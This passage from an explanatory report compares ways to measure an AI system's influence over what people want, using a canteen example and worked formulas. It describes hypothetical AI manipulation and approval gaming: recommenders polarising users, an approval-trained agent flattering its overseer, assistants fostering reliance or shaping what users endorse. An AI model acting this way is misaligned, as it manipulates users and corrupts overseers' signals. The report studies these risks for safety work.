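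The site does best with the polarising feed, which gets 90 clicks. If Nina saw that feed but kept the opinions the mixed feed would have given her, the site would get only 40. The full definition of the incentive compares two such numbers. Here they differ, so the site has an incentive to control Nina's opinions. Without the numbers in the table, the diagram can show only whether such an incentive is possible. It is possible for some set of numbers if there is a path, and for none otherwise. Ward and colleagues prove that a missing path also rules out intentionally influencing X, as they define intention.

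Once developers have found the path, they can try to cut it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the site for the clicks that a model of Nina's *original* opinions predicts, so that her later opinions no longer affect its reward. The default-action method of Farquhar and colleagues generalises this idea. Its formula, which they call a path-specific objective, is:

Score of an action = utility of the action, with the person's state as it would be under a default action

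If the mixed feed is the default, the scores are those in the table's first column of numbers. The mixed feed then scores 50 against 40, so the site chooses it and gives up the 40 extra clicks from polarising her.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing offers it no advantage and it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a path-specific recommender wouldn't try to polarise Nina, but if she became polarised for some other reason, it would show her polarising posts.

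They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became keener on whatever it showed them. Users' tastes still drifted, but more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they repeat the same topics.

The test can also make a system look safer than it is. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing the incentive to control one variable gives little protection if another variable can take its place. If developers protect Nina's political opinions but not her mood, the recommender may get the same clicks by making her angry, and change her opinions in the process. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that a recommender with a model of its users may have the incentive after all, depending on how developers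 obtained the model. For example, if they keep refitting the model to people the recommender has already influenced, Nina's changed opinions can affect its reward again.

A more recent training method for AI agents, *MONA* (2025), removes a different set of paths. The agent considers only the immediate results of each step and an overseer's approval of that step. The paper proves that such an agent has no control incentive over anything after that step, whereas an ordinary agent has one over everything that follows. The MONA agent still has a control incentive over the approval itself, so it has reason to flatter an overseer who responds to flattery.

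Unlike the other two approaches, this one gives a yes-or-no answer. A site might be able to change Nina's politics completely but have no incentive to, or have a strong incentive but little effect. As *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, the analysis describes a system's incentives given a causal graph, so someone has to draw the graph first.

### Which of them fits Ana?

| | Beliefs or goals? | Capacity or actual effect? | What someone has to supply |
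|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion dynamics | Either, if a number can represent it | Predicted effect | Who listens to whom, and how stubborn they are |
| Bayesian persuasion | Beliefs | Capacity, against a rational listener | The prior belief, both people's preferences and the possible evidence |
| Causal influence diagrams | Either | Neither, only whether there is an incentive | The diagram and, to cut the path, a default action |

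When Ana praises the fish on the stairs, the diagram shows that she has a reason to change what Ben wants, because her words affect his wish for fish, which affects what he puts on his tray. Bayesian persuasion applies only to the extent that her praise is evidence about the fish. Of the three, only opinion dynamics quantifies the change in his taste, and to use it we must first specify how much he listens to her.

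That number also has no connection with what Ben is able to do. Ana's rating can make up 4/15 of his while his POWER is 3/4, and neither formula provides a way to subtract one number from the other.

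## Could a measure of power count influence over goals?

We could try to repair the measures of power so that they respond to what Ana did on the stairs. A repaired measure should meet four requirements:

- It gives zero if Ana has no influence on what Ben wants.
- It separates changing what Ben wants from ordering for him.
- It registers an ability that Ana isn't using.
- It separates teaching from manipulation, or its designers admit that it can't.

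Oberman sets partly similar conditions for measuring an adviser's power. The measure must be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and it must equal the power of someone who acts directly when the person always complies. Oberman's measure is the largest shift the adviser could cause away from what the person would have done by default. If Ben would otherwise have soup every day but does whatever Ana says, she scores 1, the maximum, just as she would if she ordered for him. The equal scores suit Oberman's aim of showing that an AI system that can only talk may still be dangerous, but they conflict with this report's second requirement.

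The third requirement is about capacity rather than measured effect. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) calls the first potential power and the second actual power, though its potential power covers only promises and threats, not praise like Ana's. Oberman's example of unused capacity is an adviser who only recommends what the person would have done anyway. Ben loses no lunches by following such an adviser, but he can guarantee himself fewer of them, because he would follow bad advice just as readily.

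### Three candidates

The three measures below are illustrations built from existing formulas, not published proposals. Ana can make Ben want any of the three lunches, and he takes whichever one he wants.

Goal information is empowerment with Ben's goal in place of Ana's sensors:

Goal information = the maximum, over all ways of choosing Ana's actions, of I(Ana's action; Ben's later goal)

She can praise three things, each of which leads to a different goal, so the result is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If she orders for him instead, his goal stays the same, so the result is 0. When two people influence each other, we would also have to distinguish the two directions of influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines empowerment with directed information, a version of mutual information designed for two-way exchanges.

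The POWER gap compares two versions of Ana's POWER over what ends up on Ben's tray:

POWER gap = Ana's POWER if Ben's goal can respond to her − Ana's POWER if his goal is frozen

When she can persuade him, the gap is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. When she can order for him, she gets 3/4 whether or not his goal is frozen, so the gap is 0.

To calculate Ben's goal loss, we take each lunch he might have wanted when he left his desk and check whether he ends up with it. Without Ana he always does, so all three starting goals succeed, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Suppose Ana always steers him to soup. If he started out wanting rice, he now wants soup and takes it, so his starting goal fails. Only one of the three starting goals succeeds, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Ben has lost 1.58 bits, the same as if Ana had ordered soup for him every day.

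This last candidate is the human power metric with a different model of behaviour. In Heitzig and Potham's examples, the person pursues the goal throughout. If the model includes the possibility that someone talks her out of it, persuasion changes the result of the same formula.

The candidates also respond differently to weaker influence. Suppose Ana succeeds only half the time, and Ben otherwise keeps the goal he started with. (For the first two rows he starts out wanting soup, and for the last row ζ is 2.)

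| | Ana always succeeds | Ana succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal information, in bits | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| POWER gap | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Goal loss, in bits | 1.58 | 1.00 |

Goal information falls by almost two thirds, because if Ben wants soup, Ana may have praised soup or praised something else and failed to influence him. Goal loss falls by only about a third, because with ζ at 2, a goal that Ben attains half the time counts a quarter as much as one he is certain to attain.

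Goal loss fails the second requirement because it can't distinguish persuading from ordering. It also describes only one pattern of behaviour, so to score an ability that Ana isn't using, we would have to look for the worst pattern available to her. Goal information and the POWER gap already cover everything she could do, so they stay the same on days when she says nothing.

The POWER gap is also flawed, because it counts Ana's influence on Ben only if that influence gives her more control over the tray. If she can both order for him and persuade him, the gap is 0. It is also 0 if the canteen has only soup and she makes him want fish. Goal information is 1.58 bits in both cases, which seems to describe her power over what he wants better.

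The closest published measure is Kanwal and Tran's, which they use to limit influence. It is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a reference policy. One distance they suggest, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, runs from 0 to 1 bit. The distance is 1 if Ben would certainly have wanted soup and now certainly wants fish, and 0 if Ana orders the fish and he still wants soup. So their measure meets the first two requirements, but it scores what the system does rather than what it could do.

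### A warning about the fish

Suppose Ben leaves his desk wanting fish, and Ana knows today's fish is spoiled. He will choose soup if she tells him and take the fish if she keeps quiet. She isn't willing to say anything untrue or to praise the other dishes.

She can now bring about two goals, so goal information is 1 bit. She can get either soup or fish onto the tray, so her POWER is 2/3 and the POWER gap is 1/6. To calculate goal loss, suppose she always gives the warning. Ben still gets what he started out wanting if that was soup or rice, but not if it was fish. He attains two starting goals instead of three, a loss of 0.58 bits.

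| | No influence | Ana can change what Ben wants | Ana can order for Ben | Ana can give a true warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal information, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 1 |
| POWER gap | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Goal loss, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 |

All three count the warning as power over Ben. In one sense this is right, because Ana can determine whether he eats the fish by choosing whether to speak. But suppose the fish is good, and Ana can only keep quiet or say falsely that it is spoiled. Every number in the last column stays the same. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also 1 bit for both the warning and the lie.

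Describing the goals differently can let goal loss separate honest warnings from lies. Suppose the goals are "eat good soup", "eat good rice" and "eat good fish". When the fish is spoiled, Ben can't eat good fish whether or not Ana speaks, so a true warning causes no loss. A false warning still causes a loss of 0.58 bits, because he would otherwise have eaten good fish. This works only if whoever lists the goals writes down what Ben really wants and knows whether the fish is spoiled. Goal loss still can't separate good teaching from flattery, because both can lead him away from the goal he started with.

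Otherwise we need extra information, such as whether Ben's beliefs became more accurate. Kanwal and Tran propose forbidding a system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that affect someone's preferences. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the fish is fine, and Ana's warning lowers this to 10 percent. The Brier score, one of the error measures they mention, is the squared gap between his probability and the truth. If the fish is spoiled, the warning lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.01, so the rule permits it. If the fish is fine, the warning raises the score from 0.01 to 0.81, so the rule forbids it. But the rule doesn't cover Ana's praise on an ordinary day if it makes the fish seem more appealing without giving Ben any false belief.

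Asking Ben whether he endorses the change is less reliable, because until he discovers the lie, he will be as grateful for it as for the true warning. To exclude the lie, we would have to ask what he would say if he knew the facts, so we would still need to know the facts ourselves.

Consent works better here, because Ben may well have asked his colleagues to tell him when the food is off. That request covers a true warning but not a lie. But consent only helps in situations he foresaw.

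The choice of baseline can also separate the cases. We could compare what Ana does with what a decent colleague would do. If the fish is bad, a decent colleague would warn Ben, so Ana's warning makes no difference, but her silence would. If the fish is fine, a decent colleague would say nothing, so Ana's lie counts as influence. As in the casino example, the baseline then includes our judgement about what Ana ought to say.

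Nobody can calculate any of this from Ana's actions and Ben's goals alone. Two cases can have the same numbers but deserve different judgements, as with the recommender and the personal trainer that Carroll and colleagues describe. A measure that uses only those numbers can meet the fourth requirement only if its designers admit this limitation.

### Finding out what Ben wants

The lunch example specifies Ben's goals, but real people's goals have to be inferred. Kanwal and Tran accept that a system can know preferences only through behaviour, feedback and language, all of which the system may have influenced. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because they often work out a preference while answering, and their answers depend on the question's wording.

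Inferring a person's goal is hard even when no one is influencing it. In their random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated how much an observer would learn about a person's goal from one outcome. With five equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, the outcome removed only 0.50 bits. Most of the rest, 1.69 bits, remained because different actions often led to the same outcome by chance, and the other 0.14 bits remained because the person would have acted the same way for two different goals.

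The more completely Ana influences Ben, the less evidence his lunches provide about what he wanted before. If she always steers him to soup, he ends up with the same tray whether he wanted soup, rice or fish when he was at his desk.

The timing of the question therefore matters a great deal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to monitor how much power the users of a deployed system retain. From records of what people wanted and what they got, they calculate a lower limit on how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals:

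Lower limit = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q is how often they would attain it by chance. Each tray satisfies one goal in three, so q is 1/3. Suppose Ben starts out wanting each lunch equally often, but Ana always gets him to want soup by the time he reaches the counter. If we ask him what he wants while he is at his desk, he gets it a third of the time, so p equals q and the result is 0 bits. If we ask him at the counter, he gets it every day, so p is 1 and the result is 1.58 bits, the highest possible. The formula assumes that all the goals are equally likely, but at the counter Ben always wants soup. An analyst who overlooked this would report that Ben had kept all his power.

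Records can also hide Ana's influence if she is consistent. If she praises the fish every day, the records contain no information about how Ben's goal depends on what she praises, and an estimate based on them would be zero. Goal information avoids this problem in principle because it takes the maximum over everything she could do. But to estimate it, someone would have to get her to praise different dishes on different days. Testing an AI system this way would mean having it try to change what real people want.

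The opposite error is also likely. Even if Ana had no influence, her praise and Ben's choices would sometimes match by luck. With three dishes and 20 days of records, the usual estimate of mutual information would average around 0.15 bits, when it should be zero. It would need a correction, or many more days of records, to get close to zero.

Researchers also have to decide how large a change must be before it counts. The three candidates record only which lunch Ben wants most, so if fish is already his favourite, they miss Ana raising his liking for it from 60 to 90. Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by counting beliefs that grew stronger separately from beliefs that flipped. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) proposes a continuous measure of how far people move towards or away from an AI system's position, alongside the usual yes-or-no measure.

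### Using the measure as a penalty or a target

Once developers have such a measure, they may want to train AI systems to keep it low. Suppose an AI assistant takes over Ana's role. It earns 5 points if Ben avoids the spoiled fish and loses 10 points for every bit of goal loss it causes, where the goals are dishes. The penalty for warning him is almost 6 points, which is more than the reward, so the assistant says nothing.

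Penalising goal information would cause a different problem. That score covers what the assistant could do, so keeping quiet on a particular day wouldn't lower it. The assistant could lower it by getting Ben to ignore it, but then he would ignore its warnings too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that efforts to minimise manipulation could also make AI systems less useful.

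Oberman considers a cap on how much of a person's behaviour may follow the advice, and accepts that it limits helpful influence as well as harmful influence. If Ben may follow the assistant only half the time, he will eat the spoiled fish on half of the days when it warns him. The cap also has to stay in force for as long as people use the adviser. Oberman proves that certifying an adviser's influence at the start, without accounting for how long people will use it, can't guarantee any useful limit on their eventual loss.

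An alternative is to remove the reason for gaining influence. Oberman's adviser earns approval from its user, and users who rely on it more approve more. Building reliance lowers approval a little at first but raises it later. In one worked example, the later gain outweighs the early loss if the relationship is reset every 16 rounds, but not if it is reset every 15. Developers could apply such a reset without measuring anyone's goals. But users would lose the benefits of an assistant that remembers them, and the reset doesn't limit influence within a session.

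A system could also try to prevent goal loss on people's behalf. It would then protect Ben from Ana even when she is right. With dishes as the goals, stopping her true warning prevents a loss of 0.58 bits for him. If the system follows the soft rule of Heitzig and Potham with β at 5, and nothing else is at stake, it is nearly eight times as likely to silence her as to let her speak.

Even if a system is rewarded only for changes that people endorse, it can increase its reward by influencing what they endorse. Suppose an assistant earns a point for each new taste that Ben approves of at the end of the year. If it suggests ten dishes and leaves his judgement alone, he might approve of eight. If it first teaches him to trust whatever it suggests, he might approve of all ten, which would earn the assistant two more points.

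There is some evidence that approval is a weak safeguard. Developers train assistants with preference models, which predict the answers people will favour. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers took several possible answers to the same message and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. This didn't reliably reduce the risk of disempowering answers. The preference model sometimes chose a risky answer when a safer one was available, though it didn't strongly favour risky answers.

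Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend their measure for monitoring and not for training, because rewarding a system on a measurement of itself corrupts the measurement. With monitoring, people can investigate a high score before acting on it, and may find, for example, that the fish really was spoiled.

### One number or several?

A single number is useful because training needs one, and so does any rule that a system may not exceed a certain level. Several separate scores often can't rank two situations. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere. Each can do things the other can't, so to say who has more power overall, we have to weigh money against mobility. Heitzig and Potham try to derive good behaviour, such as accepting correction and keeping commitments, from one objective instead of adding a rule for each. A single formula also makes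 its designers state their trade-offs openly, whereas a company with five scores can advertise the best one.

But combining the candidates into one score would hide what kind of influence Ana has over Ben. Goal information and goal loss are both in bits, so we could average them. Ana then scores 1.58 if she can talk Ben into anything. If she can order for him, she scores (0 + 1.58)/2 = 0.79. If she can only warn him truthfully about spoiled fish, she scores (1 + 0.58)/2, which is also 0.79. A helpful warning and the loss of all choice over lunch therefore count as the same amount of power. Other weights would break this tie but create ties elsewhere.

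Even closely related measures can lead to different decisions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with how much outcomes reveal about people's goals, which cannot exceed empowerment. In their random environments, the same state scored highest on both measures only 58 percent of the time. The second measure and a lower bound on it, calculated from the human power metric, agreed on the best state only 42 percent of the time.

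Separate scores for persuasion and manipulative tactics, like those of Akbulut and colleagues, are also more useful for deciding what to do. If a model is very persuasive but rarely manipulates anyone unprompted, its developer should worry mainly about who gives it instructions. If a model often tries to manipulate people but mostly fails, its developer should change that behavior before the model gets better at manipulation.

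Keeping the scores separate still leaves some trade-offs. Kanwal and Tran require a system to stay within separate limits on influence, factual error, later regret and conflict between a person's wants. A true warning about the fish reduces factual error but uses up some of the influence limit. If that limit is tight, the system can't give the warning, even though the warning does well on the other three measures. Someone still has to decide whether greater accuracy justifies extra influence, and how much.

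An evaluator who is only reporting results has little reason to make that decision in advance. They could publish separate scores for how far a system can change what people want, how many of their starting goals those people still attain, and whether their beliefs became more accurate. Ana's warning and her lie would then differ in the score for accuracy, while her persuading and her ordering would differ in the score for changing what people want. A developer who needs a single penalty could combine the scores with weights suited to the product. For example, a medical assistant might be allowed to change people's minds more than a shopping assistant, provided it makes their beliefs more accurate.
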